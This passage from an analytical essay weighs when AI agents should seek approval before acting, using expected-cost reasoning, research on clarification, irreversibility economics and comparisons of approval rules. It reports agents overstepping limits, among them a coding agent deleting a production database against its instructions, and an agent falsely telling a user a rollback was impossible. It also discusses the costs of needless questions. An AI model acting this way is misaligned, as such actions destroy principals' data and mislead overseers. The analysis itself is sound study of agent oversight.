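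The true q may be somewhat higher. One of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the group approved it, perhaps because they were glad of the help. They blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions. The participants also had no money or data of their own at risk.

With Yan's figures and a benefit of $1,000, asking about the restart prevents an expected $1,230 of harm and loses about $54 to wrong refusals, so the agent should still ask. For the routine reply, even a small chance of a wrong refusal is another reason not to ask.

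Wrong refusals matter far more when they do as much damage as wrong actions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses an AI model that can hand a problem to a stronger one, where a wrong answer does the same harm whichever model gives it. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, the weaker one should hand over only when its own chance of error is above 20%, plus an allowance for the burden of handing over. Under that threshold, the agent would go ahead with the restart at p = 10%. The restart needs a lower threshold because wrongly refusing it usually causes a delay, not an outage.

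When the principal wants the harm to outsiders, as with the fake reviews, p is close to zero, so the inequality fails to capture that harm however large H is. Counting harm to outsiders in H helps only when the principal would object to it, as with an order cancelled for the wrong customer. The inequality also leaves out what the agent might learn by waiting, which can be another reason to delay an irreversible action.

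### One question for many actions

A company asks its agent to send 1,000 routine replies from one template. Each reply carries an expected harm of $0.32, which is too little to justify a $5 question. Asking about each reply separately would cost $5,000 and avoid an expected $320 of harm.

But the replies may not be independent. If the template gives the wrong opening hours, every reply is wrong, and otherwise all are fine. There is a 2% chance of $20,000 in harm, and one $5 question about the template avoids the same $320. An agent that applied the inequality to each reply separately would never ask that question.

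If the mistakes are unrelated, such as a misread date in one reply and a misspelt name in another, approving the template catches none of them, and the agent should send the replies without asking. Most batches will have both shared and unrelated mistakes. The single question is worth asking if the template accounts for more than about 1.6% of the expected harm, so an agent sending a large batch should nearly always ask about what the messages have in common.

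In a long task, an early mistake also spoils the later work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, argue that Horvitz's model, which covers single decisions, doesn't extend to such tasks. Their method uses the chance of an error at each step and the time a person needs to check the work, find the mistake and have the agent redo the rest. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that take the least time overall. In a five-step example, a user who has confirmed the third step should let the agent do the next two before checking again.

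In a simulated test, 48 people supervised agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished 13.54% faster with these checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The method assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, so its questions save time even when every mistake is reversible. This is further evidence against the rule that an agent can act without asking whenever it can undo the action.

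### When attention is scarce

The $5 cost of asking is also a simplification, because one question can delay others. Suppose payments have already failed, which costs $1,000 a minute, and one agent is waiting for permission to fix them. If another agent's question about a meeting reply goes first and takes a minute to answer, the delay costs $1,000.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for several agents that can all ask the same person. Each agent lacks a fact it needs for its task. It can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or ask. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The model penalizes notifying the person, the time they take to answer, each search, and each period a task remains unfinished.

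Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the chance that its answer is there is 10%. Task C is the least urgent, but only the person can resolve it. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

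They also found that asking more often can be the better policy. An agent with other work to do loses less time waiting for an answer, so it should sometimes ask immediately in cases where an idle agent should search first. In one example, this raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A designer who judged agents only by how rarely they asked would rate this policy as worse.

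The researchers' scheduling method adds a penalty for how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy, and 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that reduction came from planning each task well, since the method's cost averaged only 1.1% less than that of a method that also did this but ignored the other tasks. In larger simulations, this gap grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

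Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks under the same policies. Accounting for the other tasks saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but little or nothing when the person was always available. The 11.2% is uncertain because the researchers ran only ten sets of tasks in each setting and the results varied widely, but it is close to the 9.4% their model predicted. In both the model and the test, answers were always correct and agents never acted on a guess. The results therefore apply to questions about missing facts, and only indirectly to requests for permission.

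*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to improve the final decision by more than the cost of asking. The inequality is a special case in which the answer is yes or no and a "no" prevents the harm. An open question can be worth more. For example, asking "Restart now, or at three in the morning?" could save $19,000 even if the principal wants the restart. The paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings, including flight recommendations and online shopping.

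Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden on the user more closely. They tested eight models on four kinds of customer-service task with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question cost 1 to 3 units of attention, depending on how hard it was to read and whether it was worth asking. A valuable question had to meet four conditions:

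- The conversation doesn't already contain the answer.
- The agent can't look it up.
- The task requires it.
- The user can supply it.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. In 75% of the judgements that weren't ties, they chose the conversation with the higher attention cost as the more tiring one.

Limiting agents to one, two or three questions per task reduced the attention their questions required by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively. The agents kept 86–94% of their task scores, but this overstates how well the limits worked, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. The agents kept 49% of the improvement that came from asking when limited to one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

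The models differed greatly in how well they used their questions. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. At the same limits, the check reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% and removed 20% of the low-value questions but only 5% of the high-value ones.

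They also tried an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' method, which did not reduce the demand on the user's attention. This was a weak test of the original idea because the adapted version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the decision.

A fixed limit on questions would be risky for approvals. An agent limited to three could use its questions on the reply, the cache and the draft, and then restart the payment service without asking. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not counting confirmations that the company's policy required.

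### If the estimates are wrong

Few agents will have estimates as exact as those in the table. The decisions in all six cases stay the same if p × q × H is ten times too high or ten times too low:

| Action | Original estimate | Ten times smaller | Ten times larger | Decision at c = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | $0.32 | $0.03 | $3.20 | Act |
| Rebuildable cache | $0.12 | $0.01 | $1.20 | Act |
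| Renaming a draft | $0.04 | $0.004 | $0.40 | Act |
| Mailing 50,000 customers | $1,200 | $120 | $12,000 | Ask |
| Payment restart | $1,640 | $164 | $16,400 | Ask |
| Transfer | $344 | $34 | $3,440 | Ask |

The same holds if c is off by a factor of ten, so the four errors of the reversibility-only rule don't depend on precise numbers. If two estimates are each off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the decisions about the reply, the cache and the transfer can change. The single question about the template would also still be worth asking after a tenfold error, because it would avoid $32 of harm for $5.

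The estimated dollar savings are much less reliable than the decisions about whether to ask, and near the threshold a small error can reverse the decision. Suppose an agent is considering an office chair that would cost $60 to return, with a 10% chance that the principal doesn't want it. The agent estimates that asking would avoid $4.80 of expected harm. Asking costs $5, so it orders the chair without asking. If the estimate is right, this saves 20 cents. If the correct figure is $48, ten times the estimate, the agent loses an expected $43 each time it does this.

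Estimates of q could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate after 50 prompts was 5%. Even if q were that low, a question about the restart would avoid about $100 of harm and still be worth asking. But if the principal can't tell from the question what will happen, as with the payment screen at Citibank, q could be close to zero, which would make the question worthless.

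Needless questions can also lower q for later ones. The refusal rate in that experiment fell by roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. At that rate, each extra question would reduce the value of asking about a restart later in the session by about $5, which would double the cost of the extra question.

The case against asking about routine replies depends on c, the cost of asking. People in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision, which is worth 13 cents at $60 an hour. If that were the whole cost, a question that avoids 32 cents of harm would be worth asking. Setting c at $5 is reasonable only if a question also interrupts other work, delays the reply or makes the principal less attentive.

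Models can use these quantities fairly well when someone supplies them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same threshold for the case where a question always catches the mistake, and prove that the loss from a constant bias in the estimated chance of error grows with the size of the bias. When they told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as a question and gave it more time to reason, the share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the cost ratio alone raised the share only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding time to reason brought it to 78.8%.

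Agents are less dependable when they have to identify the stakes themselves. In Pochampally's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the human annotators more often than any other model, but raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this.

A single misunderstanding can also produce an error far larger than a factor of ten. If an agent mistakes the live payment service for a test server, it might put H at $20 instead of $20,500. It would then calculate that asking avoids only $1.60 of harm and restart the service without asking. Alexey Grigorev's agent made the same kind of mistake about his website. A fixed limit, such as requiring approval for any change to live payments, protects better here, as long as the software enforcing it doesn't rely on the agent to recognise the live system.

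## How uncertainty changes the weight of irreversibility

The inequality p × q × H > c compares asking with acting straight away, but an agent can often wait instead. Waiting matters most when the action is irreversible, because the agent can't undo it if it later learns the action was a mistake.

### The value of waiting

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's storage finds an old dataset. Storage costs $40 a month for the ten months left on the contract, so deleting the data now saves $400. In a month, the company will announce whether it will restart the project that used the data. There is a 10% chance that it will, and it would then have to spend $3,000 rebuilding the dataset if the agent had deleted it. The table compares each choice with keeping the dataset.

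| Choice | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $400 − 10% × $3,000 | $100 |
| Wait a month, then delete only if nobody needs the data | 90% × $360 | $324 |
| Ask a manager who already knows the decision | 90% × $400 − $5 | $355 |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then delete | $360 − 10% × $3,000 | $60 |

Waiting is better than deleting now only because of the announcement. Without it, the agent would pay for another month of storage and then take the same 10% risk.

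Asking also helps only if the manager knows something relevant. If the manager has no idea and says so, the agent has wasted $5. If the manager guesses with a 50% chance of being right and the agent obeys, the average gain falls to $45, less than if the agent had never asked. The manager has to be right about 59% of the time for asking to beat deleting now, and 95% of the time for it to beat waiting. A principal without information may still want to make the decision personally, but then the agent is asking for permission rather than information.

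If the announcement is due within four days, the agent should wait for it instead of asking. Four more days of storage lose about $4.80 on average, slightly less than the question costs.

Now suppose the storage provider keeps deleted data for a month for free and restores it on request. If nobody learns anything in that time, deleting still gains $100 on average. With the announcement, the agent can delete now and restore the data if the company needs it, for an average gain of $364, which is more than it would gain by asking. The undo adds $264 only because of the announcement, so an undo that expired after two weeks, before the announcement, would add nothing.

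This is a reason not to add a fixed penalty to the harm of every irreversible action. The $3,000 already counts the permanent loss. If no new information is coming, a penalty of more than $100 would make the agent keep the dataset even though deleting it is better on average.

Economists developed this idea for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that when development is irreversible and information about its consequences will arrive later, the case for postponing it is stronger than it appears to a planner who ignores that information. The extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For the dataset it is $264, the difference between waiting with the announcement and waiting without it. The month's delay costs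 $40, so waiting is worth $224 more than deleting now. If the delay cost more than about $289, the agent should delete now even though an answer was coming.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that deletes the dataset because the average gain is $100 makes this mistake. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory test that strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position.

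### When learning favours the larger commitment

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof that, for all-or-nothing choices, if waiting is already better than committing now, the prospect of better information can't reverse that. The value of committing now doesn't depend on what anyone learns later, because nobody can change the decision. Better information can only raise the value of waiting, since the decision maker is free to ignore it.

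The information must also be able to change the decision. In another of Epstein's models, a planner chooses how much farmland to pave for roads. Better information makes the planner pave less at first only if some possible news would lead to more paving later and other news would make the planner wish it had kept more farmland. Likewise, an agent shouldn't wait for a report if it would delete the dataset whatever the report contained.

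The result can fail when the choice is about how much to commit. Epstein's example is a saver who will learn more about investment returns before deciding how much to invest next year. The saver has a reason to spend less now, because spending is irreversible, but also a reason to spend more, because better information will make later investments more successful. In Epstein's model, the second reason outweighs the first if the saver is sufficiently risk-averse.

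In another of his models, a firm orders machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to order more machines.

An agent booking a hall could face a similar choice. Suppose either 50 or 150 people will want to come to an event, with equal probability. A hall for 50 costs $400 and a hall for 150 costs $1,000. Neither booking is refundable, and the agent can't switch later. Each guest pays $50 and gets a meal that costs the organizer $30.

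- *If the agent has to order the meals before it knows the turnout*, the small hall earns $600. The large hall at best breaks even.
- *If the agent will know the turnout before it orders the meals*, the small hall still earns $600, but the large hall earns $1,000 on average.

The chance to learn makes the larger non-refundable payment the better choice, because the agent needs the space to use what it learns.

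The later paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that Henry's result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Many of an agent's decisions, such as whether to send a message or delete a file, resemble Epstein's all-or-nothing case. His exceptions matter more when an agent decides how much to buy or book.

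The original argument also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, so nobody learns anything by waiting. For example, an agent may be unable to tell whether 50,000 customers will understand an announcement until some of them have read it. It could send the announcement to 100 of them first. It can't take those messages back, but any confusion reaches only one customer in 500.

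### When doing nothing is irreversible

Waiting can also close off a choice. Suppose a company has until midnight to register for a public tender. Registering requires a non-refundable $200 fee but doesn't oblige the company to bid. The agent discovers this at 11 p.m., when its principal is asleep. There is an 80% chance that the company wants to bid, and if it does, the opportunity is worth $5,000 after the fee.

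If the agent pays, it wastes an average of $40. If it asks and waits for an answer, the deadline passes and the company loses an average of $4,000. The reversibility-only rule requires the agent to ask because it can't get the fee back, but nobody can reopen the tender after the deadline either. The agent still needs authority to pay, which the principal could have given by approving small fees in advance.

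*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, makes the general point that delaying an action can gradually reduce its benefits or lose the opportunity altogether. According to the post, delay is better than acting now only if the decision maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial. An agent that assumes waiting is always safe ignores both conditions.

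### When the undo may not work

An agent often doesn't know whether somebody can undo its action. It can then average the harm over both possibilities:

H = u × H₁ + (1 − u) × H₂

Here u is the chance that the undo works, H₁ is the total harm if it does, and H₂ is the total harm if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent is about to replace a database that has a backup. If the replacement is a mistake, the company loses $2,000 in downtime and repairs if the backup works, and $500,000 if it fails. With a 99% reliable backup, the expected loss from a mistake, H, is $6,980, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the 1% chance that the backup fails. At 90% reliability, H is $51,800.

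Even a 1% chance that the backup fails can change whether the agent should ask. If there is a one in 500 chance that the principal would object, and asking catches four in five mistakes, then asking avoids $3.20 of expected harm when the backup is certain to work. That is less than the $5 cost of asking, so the agent should not ask. When the backup is 99% reliable, asking avoids about $11 of expected harm, so the agent should ask.

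People and agents have misjudged u in both directions. For example, during a code freeze in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, erased the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). LatestLY quotes him as saying that the agent had called a rollback "impossible" and claimed to have destroyed every version. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the claim. If he had accepted it, he might have given up on recoverable data.

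In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running one of Anthropic's Claude models, deleted a database at Railway that belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The backups seemed to be gone too. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't confirm whether recovery was possible, according to the AI Incident Database. The database's entry criticises Railway for keeping backups where the same failure could destroy them. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

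The deletion did considerable harm even though Railway recovered the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a 30-hour outage during which rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records. PocketOS's founder reported that the agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. When asked to explain itself, the agent called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and wrote that it should have asked first. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the case shows that an agent can have a rule about irreversible actions and still break it.

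In other cases, backups were less useful than their owners expected. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its production database in 2017 while an engineer was repairing a copy. Several of its backup systems were unusable, and the company relied on a snapshot made six hours earlier. No AI agent was involved. A support thread by mycal2, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, describes a Railway customer who had daily backups. Something had deleted the data before the oldest one was made, so every backup held an empty database. Railway recovered the data another way. An agent that checked only whether backups existed would have overestimated how much it could restore from them.

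A Swedish television series suffered a similar loss, although AI may have had nothing to do with it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved into 2027. The company in the dataset case could likewise rebuild what it lost, at a price.

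We can't estimate u from these cases, because successful restores seldom make the news. But they suggest that asking the principal is often a poor way to find out whether an undo works. PocketOS couldn't have known for certain, and even Railway was unsure for more than a day. A better check is to restore the backup to a spare server and see whether the data is there.

*Designing for Doubt* supports matching the agent's response to what it is missing. If the user left out a necessary detail, the agent should ask for it. If the agent can't confirm the state of a system, it should make one limited check, then continue if that resolves the uncertainty and hand over to a person if it doesn't. If it lacks authority for a major change, it should explain the consequences and request approval. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous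 actions and scored 75–92% for usability on authorised tasks. The test covered all three kinds of pause together, so it doesn't establish how much the checks of a system's state contributed.

### Small chances of very large harm

Averages can also mislead when a mistake could ruin the principal. Suppose a company worth $2 million has agents that delete unused servers. Each deletion saves $400 but has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the whole business. The average loss is $200 per deletion, so each one looks like a net gain of $200. But if the agents make 2,500 deletions a year and the risks are independent, the company has a 22% chance of ruin within the year.

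Many owners would refuse that gamble, because a bankrupt company can't make up its loss with later savings. This problem differs from Henry's, which arises even for planners who don't mind risk. It also affects how a designer should read the simulation by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in which ranking actions by potential harm alone led to fewer serious failures but more harm on average. A company that couldn't survive a serious failure might sensibly prefer that ranking.

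Such risks are hard to detect from experience. The first 1,000 deletions have a 90% chance of all going well. A common statistical rule is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 deletions without a failure, that is 0.3%, which would mean an average loss of $6,000 each time the agent saves $400.

An agent that takes every imaginable disaster seriously will never stop asking. If it invents a one in a million chance that a routine reply leads to an equally invented $10 billion loss, the expected harm is $10,000. The agent should give such a risk much weight only if it can identify a specific way for the harm to happen, such as deleting the only copy of the company's customer records.

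When an action could ruin the company, making it reversible can reduce the risk more than asking first. If questions caught four in five of the fatal deletions, the yearly chance of ruin would fall from 22% to about 5%, but somebody would have to answer 2,500 questions carefully. A separate backup that worked 99% of the time, and that the company could restore in time to survive, would reduce the chance to about 0.25%.

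## Written rules that combine the factors

An agent that estimated p, q and H before every action would be slow and could get the estimates wrong. Most companies write a rule in advance instead. The rule can combine the factors in several ways, and the choice determines which mistakes the agent makes.

### Five ways to write the rule

In the comparison below, an action is severe if it would do more than $10,000 of harm when the principal doesn't want it.

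- *Severe or irreversible.* The agent asks if either is true.
- *Severe and irreversible.* The agent asks only if both are true.
- *Two-way table.* The designer sorts actions by severity and reversibility, then chooses "ask" or "act" for each of the four combinations.
- *Score.* An action gets three points for being severe, two points for harm between $1,000 and $10,000, and two more for being irreversible. The agent asks if the total is three or more.
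- *Fixed limits.* The agent always asks before it pays more than $10,000, interrupts live payments or writes to more than 1,000 people. It uses the inequality for everything else.

| Action | Severe or irreversible | Severe and irreversible | Two-way table | Score | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | Ask (wrong) | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Rebuildable cache | Ask (wrong) | Act | Act | Act | Act |
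| Renaming a draft | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Mailing 50,000 customers | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Payment restart | Ask | Act (wrong) | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| $200,000 transfer | Ask | Act (wrong) | Ask | Ask | Ask |

A designer choosing between the two rules should usually pick "or", because its only errors are needless interruptions, while the "and" rule's only errors are failures to ask when asking would have prevented harm. The exception is an agent that sends so much mail that people stop reading its questions.

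The two-way table gets every case right only if the designer chooses "ask" for both severe combinations and "act" for the other two, but the agent could then decide by severity alone. Reversibility is still useful when nobody knows the size of the harm, because a permanent action leaves no chance to limit the damage if the estimate is too low.

How well the score works depends heavily on the threshold the designer sets. If the agent asks at two points, it makes the same errors as under the "or" rule, and if it asks at four, it makes the same errors as under the "and" rule. Three points works here because the designer chose it already knowing the correct answers.

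The score also counts permanent losses twice, since H already includes them. Suppose two actions would each do $5,000 of total harm if unwanted, the principal has a 5% chance of objecting to either, and only one is irreversible. At q = 0.8, asking first avoids $200 of expected harm for either action. But the irreversible action gets four points and the reversible one gets two, so the agent asks only about the irreversible one.

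All six actions have an objection probability between 1% and 10%, so testing how well a rule handles consent requires two earlier cases. When a company orders its agent to wipe 400 laptops, the agent asks anyway under the four rules other than fixed limits, because the action is both severe and irreversible. When a principal asks only for a list of conflicts, the agent moves the meeting without asking under the same four rules. Under fixed limits, neither action reaches a limit, so the agent falls back on the inequality. If moving the meeting would do $30 of harm and the principal has an even chance of objecting, asking avoids $12 of harm, so the agent should ask.

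A designer could try to repair the score by subtracting three points whenever the principal has ordered the action. The agent would then wipe the laptops without asking, but it would also make the $5,000,000 payment with three extra zeros, because the payment gets three points for severity and loses all three for the order. Multiplying the factors avoids this problem, since a large enough harm keeps the product high even when the order is unlikely to be a mistake.

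Fixed limits also cause errors. An agent that pays $12,000 in rent every month would ask every month, although this wastes only about $60 a year. More seriously, an agent could place twelve $9,000 orders with the same supplier without asking, because each order is below the payment limit. A limit on the running total would require the agent to ask.

### The Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to be cautious when a user's goals are unclear, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". Unlike the reversibility-only rule, this instruction includes the size and probability of a cost, because it refers to "expected" costs. It also applies "irreversible" to the cost instead of the action, so it covers the sales lost in the payment outage even though an engineer can reverse the restart.

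Another passage tells models to minimise "bad surprises", defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. "Unexpected" accounts for the chance of an objection. "Durable" is harder to apply to the payment service, which recovers in 20 minutes. A model could conclude that nothing durable happened if it considered only the service, but it would conclude the opposite if it considered the lost sales.

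One of the document's examples shows how cautious OpenAI wanted its models to be. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved answer, the model offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that is all right. Showing the list makes sense, because the model has to guess which newsletters the user reads. The question about archiving is harder to justify, because the user can easily reverse archiving. The model could archive the emails and report what it did, although a user who wanted them deleted would then have to ask again.

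For longer tasks, the document requires the model and user to agree on a scope: which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop to ask. For a business trip to London, the model proposes flights, three hotel nights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The user's single approval then covers many purchases, including nonrefundable ones. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users confirm trivial actions out of habit.

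The model must not go beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. This rule would stop an agent from moving a meeting when its principal asked only for a list, but it would also make the agent ask some questions that most of Pochampally's annotators would have found unnecessary.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, and released a further update on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the principle on controlling side effects moved from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets the move, but passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice,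 given what users could already permit. The root level still includes a related instruction that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a useful precaution against mistaking a live system for a practice one.

The new version also covers instructions a user may later regret, such as sending an angry email. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model can raise the issue, but it can't act as if the user has already changed their mind just because it expects them to. A high probability of objection is therefore a reason to ask, but it doesn't authorize the model to refuse on the user's behalf.

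### Tiers and classes

The AWS tiers amount to an "or" rule with a middle step, in which the agent acts and tells an operator. An agent following them would correctly stop before the payment restart and the $200,000 transfer, but would also stop needlessly before the routine reply and the cache deletion.

AWS also recommends measures that could make the questions more useful. Software filters out actions that break a policy before a person sees them, so reviewers spend their time on unclear cases. Each approval request states the action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. The Citibank staff who approved a $900 million payment lacked a clear statement of its impact. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The designer still has to decide what is safe, because doing nothing would make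 the company miss the midnight tender deadline.

AWS cites Kiro, the coding agent involved in the December 2025 interruption, as an example of graduated autonomy. In one of its two modes a person reviews each action, and in the other the agent has full autonomy for workflows the user trusts. This is coarser than the three tiers, because the user trusts or distrusts a whole workflow, and a trusted workflow can still contain a dangerous step.

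*Magentic-UI* applies its "or" rule only to actions its developers couldn't classify in advance, so an action wrongly labelled "never irreversible" would not be judged.

Banks need finer distinctions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose twelve classes of action in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, and describe reversibility as the organising variable.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
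|---|---|---|
| A1–A2, read and analyse | Querying transactions | Not applicable |
| A3–A4, draft and recommend | Drafting an email for a person to send | Fully reversible |
| A5, write internally | Adding a case note | Reversible |
| A6, commit internally | Closing a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7, communicate externally | Notifying a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8, transact within bounds | Blocking a card | Partially reversible |
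| A9, move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10, file with a regulator | Reporting suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11, change access or infrastructure | Deploying software to a live system | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12, delegate | Creating another agent | Amplifying |

Despite the description, the order also reflects how much harm each class can do. Engineers can often roll back a deployment, yet it ranks above a wire transfer. The payment restart probably belongs in the same class, so a bank that required approval for A9 and above would handle both the restart and the $200,000 transfer correctly. But the routine reply and the message to 50,000 customers are both in A7, so no cut-off by class can separate them. A bank would also need to know the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data and the impact on customers, which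 Hsu and colleagues record separately.

When an agent asks depends on a separate scale of autonomy, not on the classes. At one level, a person approves every material action. At the next, the agent does the whole task and asks when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At the highest level, the agent acts within limits that software enforces, and a person hears about it afterwards.

To qualify for the level at which a person approves everything, a bank must show from its records that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent at the next level up, regardless of its settings. They also suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect proposal and intercepting it before it takes effect. The share of these errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of q,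 which is the hardest quantity to know from outside. If reviewers caught one error in 20, the bank would have a strong reason to replace some questions with firm limits.

### Environmental principles and injunctions

Governments faced a similar drafting problem in 1992, when they adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

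The "or" alone would cover trivial but permanent damage, as it does for agents, but "cost-effective" limits this. A $5 question that avoids 32 cents of expected harm isn't cost-effective, so an agent that followed the whole principle would send the routine reply without asking. It would still ask about the payment restart, and it couldn't use uncertainty about the outage as a reason not to.

American courts use an "and" rule when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until the court has decided the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants such an order must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are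 likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. Showing only that irreparable harm was possible was not enough. The Court added that even a likely injury to the animals would not outweigh the need for realistic naval training.

Irreparable harm has a narrower meaning than permanent harm. In *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985), a federal appeals court required an injury that was "both certain and great", and held that a recoverable financial loss did not ordinarily qualify unless it threatened the existence of the business. A mistaken deletion that bankrupts a company would meet this standard, while a wrongly sent meeting reply is too small to count.

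The payment outage shows why designers can't simply copy the legal standard. A court can let a harmful act go ahead because it may later order the losing side to pay for the damage. An AI agent has no money, and a company that loses $20,000 of sales through its own agent's mistake may have nobody to recover the money from, which would make a purely financial loss permanent.

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote the comparison as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

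P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

P is the probability that the person asking for the order is in the right, Hₚ is the irreparable harm they would suffer without it, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court wrongly grants it. The inequality for asking has a similar structure, with the chance of an objection in place of P. For the restart, a 10% chance of $20,500 in harm comes to $2,050. If a wrongful halt would forfeit a $1,000 benefit, the other side of the formula comes to 90% of that, or $900, so a court would halt the restart.

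An agent's question does less damage than an injunction. An injunction can block a lawful act for months, so the court has to count the whole loss to the other side. An agent usually gets its answer sooner and can then go ahead, so the inequality includes only the burden of asking and, where it matters, the chance of a wrong refusal. Agents can therefore ask on weaker evidence than a court would need to grant an injunction.

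Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking and didn't mean to replace the traditional test. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that such decisions involve factors nobody can quantify. The same objection applies to agents when an action could damage someone's trust or dignity, and a designer can partly answer it by setting a fixed limit on those actions.

### The case for a fixed reversibility test

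Every rule that gets all six cases right relies on somebody's estimate of harm. A defender of the reversibility-only rule can argue that these estimates are the weak point of such rules. An agent may mistake a live system for a test server or read too much into a vague instruction, and an attacker may persuade it that a dangerous action is harmless. An agent that must ask before every irreversible action has to ask even if it makes one of these errors. An auditor can also check compliance by comparing the agent's irreversible actions with the approvals it received.

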